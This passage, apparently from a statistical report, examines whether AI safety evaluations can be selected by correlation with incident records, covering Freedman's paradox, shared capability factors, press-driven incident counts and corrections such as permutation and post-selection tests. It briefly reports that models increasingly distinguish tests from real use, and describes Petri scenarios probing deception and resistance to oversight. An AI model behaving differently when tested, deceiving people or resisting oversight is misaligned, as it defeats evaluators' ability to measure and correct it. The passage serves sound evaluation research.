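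Zhou, Chahal and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Lasso and Stepwise Regression in Psychological Data*, reached a similar view using correlated predictors, which are more like evaluation scores. Across 240 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and noise, the median forecasting error was 0.66 for stepwise selection at a 0.15 threshold and 0.65 for the lasso. The mean error was 3.15 for stepwise selection and 0.64 for the lasso, because stepwise selection occasionally produced very large errors. A version of stepwise selection with a heavier penalty on extra predictors avoided them. On real data from 141 adolescents, with 33 candidate predictors of disruptive behaviour, stepwise selection forecast about as well as the lasso.

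These results don't show that the retained predictors are the right ones. Hastie and colleagues measured only forecasts, and they note that the methods might compare differently if judged on finding the true predictors. Zhou and colleagues did judge methods that way, on a scale where 1 is a perfect list and 0 is no better than chance. Even their most accurate method, a heavily penalized lasso, hardly ever scored above 0.4 unless there were only five candidates or 80% of the candidates were noise. The good forecasting results therefore support stepwise selection for a developer forecasting model 41's incidents, but not for a regulator choosing which evaluations to name or a funder comparing how much each one matters.

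Some statisticians defend selection for describing which variables matter. Sauerbrei and Kipruto (2026), in *Multivariable model-building*, teach that backward elimination is "often a suitable procedure" and that the full equation is unsuitable for anyone who wants more than a forecast, though they add that every selection strategy has problems. Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, make recommendations, which they plan to test by simulation, based on the number of rows per candidate predictor, counting candidates that selection later drops. Above 25 rows per candidate, they say selection may generally work well, though it can still be unstable for small effects. They generally advise against it at 10 or below. The table of AI models has two rows per candidate, and with 20 evaluations it would need more than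 500 models to pass 25. If the harm column recorded only whether a model had caused a serious incident, the count would include only rows with the rarer outcome. If eight of the 40 models had caused one, there would be 0.4 such rows per evaluation.

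## What evaluation scores and incident records look like as data

The invented table has 40 models, 20 evaluations and a harm column we assumed was accurate. A real table would probably have fewer models and several times as many evaluations, and both differences make Freedman's paradox worse. The real harm column would also depend on how many people use each model and how closely journalists follow it, which can make an evaluation appear to predict harm even in new data.

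### Few models, many of them related

A model can fill a row only if it has both evaluation scores and a harm record. Nearly all developers of leading models publish capability scores, but they publish few safety scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, has a table showing which of nine evaluations of safety and related qualities developers reported for seven leading models. Most of the 63 cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine. Researchers can fill the gaps by running the evaluations themselves, but this still produces few rows. For *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety evaluations for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models, and only 18 had usable results on three of the four.

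Incident records are harder to match to models. Outside observers generally cannot tell which model a harmful system runs on, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). If a shop's chatbot causes an incident, the press may name the shop without learning whose model the chatbot used. Many other incidents involve single-purpose systems, such as those that rank search results, which have no scores on these evaluations.

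Wang and colleagues' results show that correlations across a handful of models can be misleading. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless agent behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

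Eighteen models provide fewer than 18 independent observations if one company made several of them. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from 0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Wang and colleagues also tested 41 models from 12 developers on two kinds of safety. Among developers with at least three models, they estimated that, after adjusting for scores on general-knowledge tests, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in one kind of safety and more than half in the other.

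### Hundreds of evaluations

There is no such shortage of evaluations to use as columns. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety evaluations in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and there are capability evaluations as well. In 79% of the 210, the main or only result is a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A pass rate doesn't measure how often users make such requests. A model that fails on 2% of a common kind of request may do more harm than one that fails on 20% of a rare kind, so even a well-made evaluation may be only weakly related to incidents. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

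One evaluation can also supply several columns. A typical safety evaluation consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, which is usually another AI model with instructions for grading the replies. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five evaluations that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They gave all five prompt sets to 13 open models and graded every reply with all five scorers, which made 25 pairs of prompt set and scorer. They generated each reply only once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

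The choice of scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than the choice of prompts did. The rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. This pattern held for eight of the 13 models, but it is only suggestive because the sample is small. Some individual differences were very large. ForbiddenQuestions had an unsafe rate of 97% with its own scorer and about 12% with the scorer from another evaluation, JailbreakBench. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank throughout, while one model specialised for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

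Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Different evaluations ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average for privacy was only 0.29, so a "privacy" column means little unless the reader knows which evaluation it came from. A researcher who tries several scorers and keeps the one that best matches the harm column has searched through up to 25 columns, even if they mention only five evaluations in the final paper.

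### The shared factor

A set of 60 evaluations rarely measures 60 different things. A model that is good at mathematics also tends to be good at coding and science questions, so many scores rise and fall together. A shared factor causes this, and researchers usually interpret it as general capability.

One way to measure how strongly evaluation scores are correlated is to calculate their first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analyses 12 evaluations, this component captures 79.4% of the variation. It would rarely capture more than 15% in a table of the same size if the scores were unrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten evaluations across 156 models.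 The figure in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) is almost 70%, though its data support up to three factors. The highest figure, 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), comes from only five evaluations and 19 models.

The share of variance that the first component captures depends on what the evaluations test. *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models cognitive tasks like those psychologists use with people, finds that the first component captures only 39% and that describing the scores takes two dimensions.

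*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety evaluations with general capability across dozens of models. It found that many of the evaluations followed the shared factor, correlating highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. The title refers to the danger that developers could present an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

Newer figures are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a widely used capability rating. Wang and colleagues compared a combined score on two knowledge tests with two safety measures. Across 21 models, the score's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks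 was +0.08. With about 40 models, the two correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, so the sizes of these relations are unsettled.

How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. In R-Judge, one of the evaluations Wang and colleagues ran, a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, but the share of harmless records labelled correctly, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. A researcher could therefore describe R-Judge as closely tied to capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on the score used.

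### Incident counts

The best-known source for the harm column is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive whose human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that the annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news automatically, and it counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

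The OECD counts many more incidents than the AIID, even though its definition is narrower. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). California's law on frontier AI classifies some cases of a model deceiving its developer as "critical safety incidents", even if nobody has been harmed. There is also no settled rule for whether to count a recurring failure once or each time it occurs.

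The answer to that last question can change a count by several orders of magnitude. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries summarised large numbers of conversations. When they counted individual instances, they found two for 2024 and at least 10,000 for 2025. In the OECD's monitor they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general news stories.

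Both databases depend on the press. Hoffmann warns that the AIID over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can make themselves heard, and poor coverage of slow or diffuse harm. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language.

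Experts also disagree about how serious the incidents are. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two reviewers independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a small sample, but a harm column weighted by severity would contain a lot of error.

Errors in the scores and in the harm column make real predictors harder to detect. If the errors are random and make up half the variation in both columns, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.3 would reach significance at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time. An evaluation unrelated to harm would still reach significance 5% of the time, so false positives make up a larger share of the significant results.

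### Popularity and recorded harm

Errors in the harm column are not all random, because popular models produce more incident reports. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes together three quantities:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

In their self-harm case, they estimated the number of harmful conversations by extending OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. Their estimate rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half, even though total harm grew by two thirds.

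A model's popularity can also affect what share of its incidents is recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between an event and a database entry, from someone detecting the harm to the report fitting the database's definition. Suppose model A has 100 million users, model B has 10 million, and each causes ten incidents per million users. If B's incidents have a 50% chance of getting through each stage, the database will contain 1.6% of them, or one or two entries. If journalists pay more attention to A, so that its incidents have a 60% chance at each stage, the database will contain 4.7% of them, or about 47 entries. A then has about 30 times as many recorded incidents as B, and still looks three times as dangerous after dividing by the number of users, although the risk to each user is the same.

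Popularity can then make capability scores correlate with incident counts. A large developer can afford both the training that raises scores and the distribution that brings in users. People may also choose models partly by their published scores, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) assume in a simulation of the AI market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of the number of users, and all models have the same number of recorded incidents per user. The logarithm of the incident count is then the logarithm of the number of users plus a constant, so capability also has a correlation of 0.6 with the log incident count, even though the more capable models are no more dangerous to use.

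This is confounding, where a correlation between a score and harm comes from a third variable, here popularity. (If high scores themselves attract users, popularity is strictly a step between the score and the incidents, but the correlation still doesn't show that the model is more harmful per use.) Testing on the next 20 models will usually expose a noise predictor that passed by luck, as in Freedman's paradox, but it won't expose a confounded evaluation, because the new models will also have more incidents if they have more users. To correct for confounding, the researcher has to measure how much people use each model and how likely the press is to report its failures, and companies publish little usage data.

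A developer can still use a confounded evaluation to forecast the number of reports about model 41, as long as the link between capability and popularity holds. But the evaluation isn't a reliable basis for regulation, because a threshold on it might restrict the most popular models without making any of them safer.

It is hard to say how strong this effect is in practice. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. That comparison covers all kinds of AI systems, so the correlation may be different among general-purpose models alone.

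### Twenty models and sixty evaluations

To see how much chance alone can do with data of this shape, suppose a researcher has 20 models and 60 evaluations, all of them noise and independent of one another. With more predictors than rows, neither Freedman's screen nor backward elimination can begin. The researcher instead correlates each evaluation with harm separately. For a correlation r across n models, the test statistic is

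t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 20 models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value is above 0.44 (|t| > 2.10). On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 evaluations will reach significance, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.55, which appears to explain 30% of the variation in harm and has a naive p-value of about 0.01. If three evaluations reach significance and the researcher puts them into one regression, R² will usually be a little above 0.5, and the F-test's naive p-value will be below 0.01.

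Related models make this worse. In an extreme case, the 20 models are ten pairs, and the two models in each pair have identical scores and identical harm. The correlations are then the same as in a table with ten rows, but the researcher still uses the threshold for 20 rows, which is 0.44. About 20% of noise evaluations will exceed it, so about 12 of the 60 will pass instead of three.

A shared factor has a different effect. Suppose it accounts for 75% of the variation in every evaluation, as in the study of 156 models, and that it has nothing to do with harm. A large-sample approximation gives the following:

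| | 60 independent noise evaluations | 60 noise evaluations with a shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number significant at 5% | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one is significant | 95% | about 37% |
| Average number significant, when any are | 3 | about 8 |
| Number of independent tests with the same chance of a false alarm | 60 | about 9 |

The average stays at three because each evaluation still has a 5% chance of passing the significance test, but the evaluations now tend to pass or fail together. Most tables contain no false alarms, and those with one often have several more. If eight evaluations are significant, all eight may reflect a single coincidence between the shared factor and the harm column, so they may not be eight separate pieces of evidence.

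If the shared factor is related to recorded harm, for instance because capable models are popular, far more evaluations will be significant. With the correlation of 0.6 from the earlier example, each evaluation has a true correlation of about 0.52 with the logarithm of the incident count, and on average about 40 of the 60 will be significant. These correlations are real, but if all 60 evaluations measure the factor equally well, chance determines their order. Each has a one in 60 chance of coming first, and the winner in one set of 20 models has the same chance of winning in another.

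Entering several evaluations in the same regression doesn't settle which of them matters. With five that share a factor this strong, each coefficient's standard error is 1.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, about the same loss of precision as dropping more than two thirds of the models. Suppose cyberattack tasks predict harm and the other four evaluations add nothing to that prediction. With 20 models, forward selection could easily choose a mathematics test first and then leave out the cyberattack tasks because they appear to add too little. A regulator who relied on the result would require every developer to run the mathematics test instead of the cyberattack tasks.

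## Retrospective comparisons of evaluations with later outcomes

No published study appears to have selected AI evaluations by the p-values of their association with incident counts. With no published list of harm-predicting evaluations to check, the case for worrying about Freedman's paradox here rests on the arithmetic and the shape of the data. Poor incident records may partly explain the apparent lack of studies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* sorted the history of autonomous-vehicle incidents into phases, and the phases it inferred from the AI Incident Database alone agreed with California's mandatory reports barely better than chance.

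Researchers who need a link between safety and incidents have had to assume one. In the market simulation by Dave and colleagues, a developer's chance of an incident in each round starts at 20%, falls with the share of its investment that goes to safety and rises with its market share. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the link by comparing safety evaluations with behaviour on other tests, which they call stand-ins for real-world harm. After adjusting for knowledge scores, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between resisting jailbreaks and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. Some correlation is unsurprising because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when developers were resampled.

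The closest remaining evidence uses two other outcomes: misbehaviour rates and people's ratings of chatbots. A misbehaviour rate is the share of a deployed model's responses that a grader marks as undesired, so it measures behaviour, not harm.

### Four chatbots and 160 evaluations

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, asked whether cheap automated evaluations can replace expensive human judgement. They scored four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 evaluations, many of them subject sections of larger tests. Paid annotators compared each model's replies with those of ChatGPT 3.5, across a total of more than 13,000 conversations, and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. At least three people judged each comparison. Averaging these preferences by topic gave each model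 55 human scores.

Most of the evaluations correlated strongly with most of the human scores. Human scores for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most evaluations. On three other topics (safety, conversations designed to draw out dishonest replies, and conversations designed to draw out harmful replies), models with higher evaluation scores tended to get worse human scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

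Schaeffer and colleagues also used regression to try to predict the human scores from about 150 evaluations. They fitted each regression on three of the four models and predicted the scores of the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. They caution against over-interpreting this result, because they had only four models and assumed a linear relation, and they decline to draw strong conclusions about which individual evaluations matter. But they conclude that evaluations can serve as fast, cheap proxies for human ratings.

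### What chance produces with four models

The correlation between two columns of scores is the cosine of the angle between them after the analyst subtracts each column's average. A column of four scores is an arrow in four dimensions, and subtracting the average confines it to three. If an evaluation's scores are normally distributed noise, its arrow is equally likely to point in any direction within those three dimensions. Parallel slices of equal thickness from a sphere have equal curved surface area, so the correlation is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

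Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, found by experiment that correlations between unrelated variables, computed from samples of four, spread roughly evenly between −1 and 1. He drew 750 such samples from records of criminals' heights and middle-finger lengths, then paired the heights in one sample with the finger lengths in the next, so that no real relation remained.

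With four models, the naive p-value is simply 1 − |r|, so |r| has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Among 160 independent noise evaluations, eight would exceed this threshold on average, and the strongest would have an average |r| of 160/161, or about 0.99. With 20 models, the strongest of the 160 would typically have an |r| of about 0.61. A Bonferroni correction for 160 tests with four models would require an |r| above 0.9997, which even an excellent evaluation would rarely reach, because its scores contain some measurement error.

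Schaeffer and colleagues call it promising that every human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some evaluations. But if the scores on 160 evaluations were independent random noise, there would still be a 99.97% chance that at least one evaluation had a correlation beyond ±0.95 with any given human score.

Some analyses have even less data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) rates the quality of medical evaluations and reports that better-rated ones track safety more closely, with r = 0.970 and p = 0.156, which together imply only three data points. It also reports a perfect rank correlation with a p-value of 0.000, but two rankings of three items would be identical or exactly reversed by chance one time in three. The paper does call for validation on more evaluations and on real clinical outcomes before anyone treats its ratings as predictive.

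Independent noise can't explain the main finding about the Llama models, because it would make about half of the correlations negative, and most were positive. Model size is a likelier explanation. The four models belong to one family and differ mainly in their number of parameters, so anything that grows with size will correlate with anything else that does. If human ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, then even the disk space each model takes up, which is roughly proportional to the parameter count, would have a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings and a p-value of 0.04, although disk space doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers. The correlations do show that larger Llama 2 models tend to score better on both the evaluations and the human ratings, but they don't show whether an evaluation captures what people like or only tracks size.

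The same limit applies to the structure that Schaeffer and colleagues find in the correlations. They break down the 160-by-55 correlation table and find only three underlying dimensions, which they interpret as a general ability factor plus subtler patterns, including one for safety. They give the maximum possible number as four, but for ordinary correlations it is three, because subtracting the average from each evaluation's four scores leaves only three independent values. Random numbers would therefore also give three dimensions. The dominance of the first dimension is informative, and it is what one would expect if model size drives most of the scores.

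### Leaving one model out

With 150 predictors and three models, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. R² is 1 whatever the predictors are, so only the model left out provides a test. Testing on that model guards against the kind of overfitting in Freedman's example, but only weakly here, because it is also a Llama 2 model. To predict the 13-billion-parameter model from the other three, the regression only has to interpolate along a fairly smooth curve between its neighbours. A regression on size alone might do as well, and comparing the two would show how much the evaluations add.

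The 55 sets of predictions also aren't separate successes. When many sets of coefficients fit equally well, analysts usually choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. The prediction for the missing model is then a weighted sum of the other three models' ratings on the same topic. The weights depend only on the evaluation scores, so they are the same for all 55 topics if the predictors stay the same.

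Plotting many topics together can also make the predictions look better than they are. If some topics get high ratings from every model and others get low ones, an analyst could ignore the evaluations, predict each model's rating on a topic by averaging the other three models' ratings, and still get points close to the line of perfect prediction.

### Old conversations and new models

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses an outcome closer to deployment. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, which can measure how often its models misbehave in real conversations but can't share those conversations with outsiders. They tested whether outsiders could get similar results from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT.

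One study took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the last reply from each and had five newer OpenAI models write a replacement. One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded all the replacements for 19 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The study then compared each category's rate in the replacements with its rate in at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

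Across all categories and models, the WildChat rates correlated with the real rates at 0.65. The real rates covered four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also hid it from the grader. In the categories where the reasoning had been available, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

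This design largely avoids Freedman's paradox because nobody searched through a list of evaluations for the best match. Each category has one predictor, the rate of the same misbehaviour in the replayed conversations. But both rates come from the same kind of grading. If the grader wrongly counts some harmless replies as misbehaviour, it will probably do so in both sets of conversations, and the two rates will agree more closely than the true ones do.

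### Categories and models

A correlation of 0.65 across all categories says little about whether WildChat can tell a better model from a worse one. Some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others in every model, and a method that captures only this difference can get a very high correlation. In this invented example, the replayed conversations put the three models in exactly the wrong order both times:

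| Misbehaviour rate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault, real use | 0.80% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| Common fault, replayed | 1.25% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| Rare fault, real use | 0.00080% | 0.00100% | 0.00125% |
| Rare fault, replayed | 0.00125% | 0.00100% | 0.00080% |

The correlation across all six pairs of real and replayed rates is 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, which is usual for rates this far apart. Within each fault, the correlation is −1. A developer could use these results to predict which faults will be common, but would pick the least safe model if they used them to choose the safest one.

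Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the five models within each category, once by the real rate and once by the WildChat rate. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.00002. This is better evidence that WildChat rates reflect differences between models. But the p-value may be too small if rates in different categories rise and fall together, for example because newer models misbehave less in general. In the extreme case, all 18 categories would give the same ranking of the five models, and two random rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17% of the time.

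*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would have the lower misbehaviour rate. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. With the private data, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across categories and models, but the method did not beat a simple forecast of no change for GPT-5.4.

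WildChat did worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That makes sense, since the conversations are mostly short and date from before people commonly gave chatbots long tasks with tools. But the size of the gap is uncertain. These six make up most of the eight categories with an average error of 3.6-fold, so a few enormous misses probably account for much of the gap. The six also include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which occur in ordinary chat too. Sheahan and Carroll don't say whether they chose the six before seeing the errors. If the errors influenced the choice, the gap is exaggerated, just as a coefficient is when an analyst keeps it because it is large.

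### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an evaluation tool from the AI company Anthropic. In Petri, one model, the auditor, acts out scenarios that might lead the tested model to deceive people, help with crimes or resist oversight. Other models, the judges, then score the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 scenarios, two auditors and three judges, which gives 1,086 sets of scores per tested model. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios invite a given misbehaviour.

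Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned in the responses, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both.

The result is surprising because the two tests look so different. WildChat consists of ordinary conversations, some of them just a greeting, while Petri's scenarios are artificial and often extreme. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two possible explanations. WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality and provide little information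 about rare, serious misbehaviour. They say they don't know which is right.

Release dates complicate both readings. The Petri scores come from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which shows models improving over time. Claude models from September 2025 did better than those from May, a November model did better still, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period. WildChat scores show a similar trend. Any two tests on which newer models do better will rank models from different dates in much the same order. Model size has the same effect in the Llama family. Sheahan and Carroll also used release dates to identify the models behind some unlabelled points on the chart.

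Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the judge is an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models. Changing the judge to OpenAI's o3 barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 could share the bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### Choosing between evaluations that agree

If an accurate harm record for the 11 models became available, only two of the 55 pairs of models could show whether WildChat or Petri predicted it better. The two tests order the other 53 pairs identically, so they are right or wrong together on those. Even if the tests were equally good, there would be about an even chance that one of them correctly ordered both of the pairs on which they disagree.

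Adding more models would help, but slowly. If one test is right on three quarters of the pairs of models where the two tests disagree, a researcher would need about 30 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the tests disagree on two of every 55 pairs, the researcher would need harm records for about 40 models, and probably more because the pairs overlap.

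The tests can also differ in how well they predict harm, even though they agree so closely. If one test has a correlation of 0.6 with harm and 0.973 with the other test, the second test's correlation with harm could be anything from 0.40 to 0.77. Eleven models are far too few to narrow that range.

Which reading is right matters most to a regulator, because developers will work to improve whichever score the rule is based on. If the second reading is right, a company could improve its WildChat score by reducing everyday mistakes, without changing how its model behaves in high-stakes situations. Researchers could investigate this by comparing WildChat scores with Petri's separate scores for deception, harmful cooperation and other behaviours, rather than with its overall score. They could also train a model to make fewer everyday mistakes and see whether its behaviour in the high-stakes scenarios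 improves too.

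## Corrections that use the same data

Getting harm records for another 20 models could take years. A researcher who can't wait can still account for the search by estimating how good a result the same search would produce if every evaluation were noise. The methods for doing this differ in what they guarantee and in how many real predictors they miss.

### Correcting for the number of tests

With 60 evaluations, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. With 20 models, an evaluation needs a correlation with harm of about 0.69 in absolute value to pass, up from 0.44. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however strongly the evaluations correlate with one another. But real predictors often fail the corrected test too. An evaluation with a true correlation of 0.6 would pass the uncorrected test a little over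 80% of the time, but would pass the corrected test just under 30% of the time.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The researcher sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 2 × 0.05/60 and so on, and keeps every evaluation up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of noise among the retained evaluations, at 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. The procedure gains power mainly when many of the evaluations do predict incidents. Because a shared factor makes false alarms occur together, an average of 5% could mean no noise in the lists from most tables and almost nothing but noise in the lists from a few.

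Neither correction accounts for confounding. In the earlier example where capable models had more users, about 40 of the 60 evaluations were significant, and Benjamini–Hochberg would usually keep most of them.

These guarantees also average over the tables where the search finds the right evaluation. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. They computed a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval for whichever candidate came first. The intervals contained the winner's true effect 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when that effect was zero. A regulator who picked the wrong evaluation would therefore also be more likely to get an interval that misses its true effect.

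### Shuffling the harm column

A permutation test can account for the whole search. The researcher leaves the evaluation scores in place, shuffles the harm figures across the models, and reruns every step of the selection, including any screening and refitting. Repeating this thousands of times shows how well the procedure fits when no evaluation is related to harm. If the fit is at least as good in 299 of 9,999 shuffled tables as in the real one, the p-value is (299 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.03.

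A permutation test that repeats the 25% screen on each shuffled table removes the paradox in Freedman's design. The shuffled tables produce values of F similar to the real table's, so a typical table of pure noise would have a permutation p-value near 0.5 instead of below 0.001.

Shuffling also accounts for the correlations between evaluations, because each model's scores stay together. With 60 independent evaluations, the strongest correlation has to reach about 0.69, the same as under Bonferroni. If a shared factor explains 75% of the variation in each evaluation, the threshold is about 0.62, based on a large-sample approximation. The evaluation with a true correlation of 0.6 would then pass a little under half the time.

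But a small p-value only shows that harm is related to something in the table. If cyberattack tasks are a strong predictor, the whole equation will fit better than the ones from shuffled data even if the other four retained evaluations are noise. Buja and Brown proposed a test for each step of forward selection, which compares the largest available t-statistic with the largest one in simulated noise. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, found that this test becomes increasingly conservative at later steps. At the second step, for example, it compares the second-largest statistic in the real data with the largest in the simulated data.

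Very small samples also limit how low the p-value can go. Four models, as in the Llama 2 study, have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, including the real one. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042, and it reaches that only if the real ordering beats all 23 others.

The test also assumes that every ordering of the harm figures would be equally likely if the evaluations were noise. This assumption fails for model families, because successive models from one developer tend to have similar scores and similar harm records, and shuffling separates them. In the earlier example of ten identical pairs, about 20% of noise evaluations pass the significance threshold in the real table but only about 5% do in the shuffled tables, so an ordinary number of passes looks exceptional.

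One remedy is to shuffle model families as blocks. Ten pairs of models still allow more than 3.6 million orderings, but five developers with four models each allow only 120, and four developers allow only 24. Developers with different numbers of models also can't simply be swapped. Shuffling only within each developer avoids that problem, but it treats the developer's older and newer models as interchangeable, which is doubtful when both scores and incident counts rise over time.

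### Tests that condition on the selection

Another approach corrects the p-value of each retained evaluation. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) developed it for the lasso in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, and Tibshirani and colleagues developed it for forward selection and related procedures. Both methods measure how surprising an estimate is among only the possible harm columns that would have led to the same selection.

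Forward selection picks cyberattack tasks first, with a positive sign, only if their correlation with harm is larger than every other evaluation's correlation in absolute value. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the harm figures, and later steps add more inequalities. The analyst holds fixed the part of the harm column that is unrelated to the coefficient being tested. The inequalities then reduce to a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the estimate. The test compares the estimate with a bell curve cut off at those limits, instead of a complete one. With everything in standard errors, the one-sided p-value for an estimate z is

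p = [Φ(b) − Φ(z)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)]

where Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x. Among all the noise evaluations that the procedure selects, exactly 5% will have a p-value below 0.05.

A simple correction is enough for Freedman's screen when the predictors are uncorrelated. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that if an analyst tests a predictor only when its p-value is below some cut-off, dividing the p-value by the cut-off makes it valid again. A predictor that passes a 25% screen is therefore significant at the 5% level only if its original p-value is below 0.0125. That p-value has to come from the first fit, because the second underestimates the residual variance.

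Tibshirani and colleagues tried their method on data from 67 men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, with eight candidate predictors of a blood marker. The first four predictors that forward selection chose looked significant in ordinary tests, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.021 for the third and fourth. The corrected p-values for those two were 0.184 and 0.172, so only the first two remained significant. An analyst who reads several corrected p-values still has to allow for multiple testing among them.

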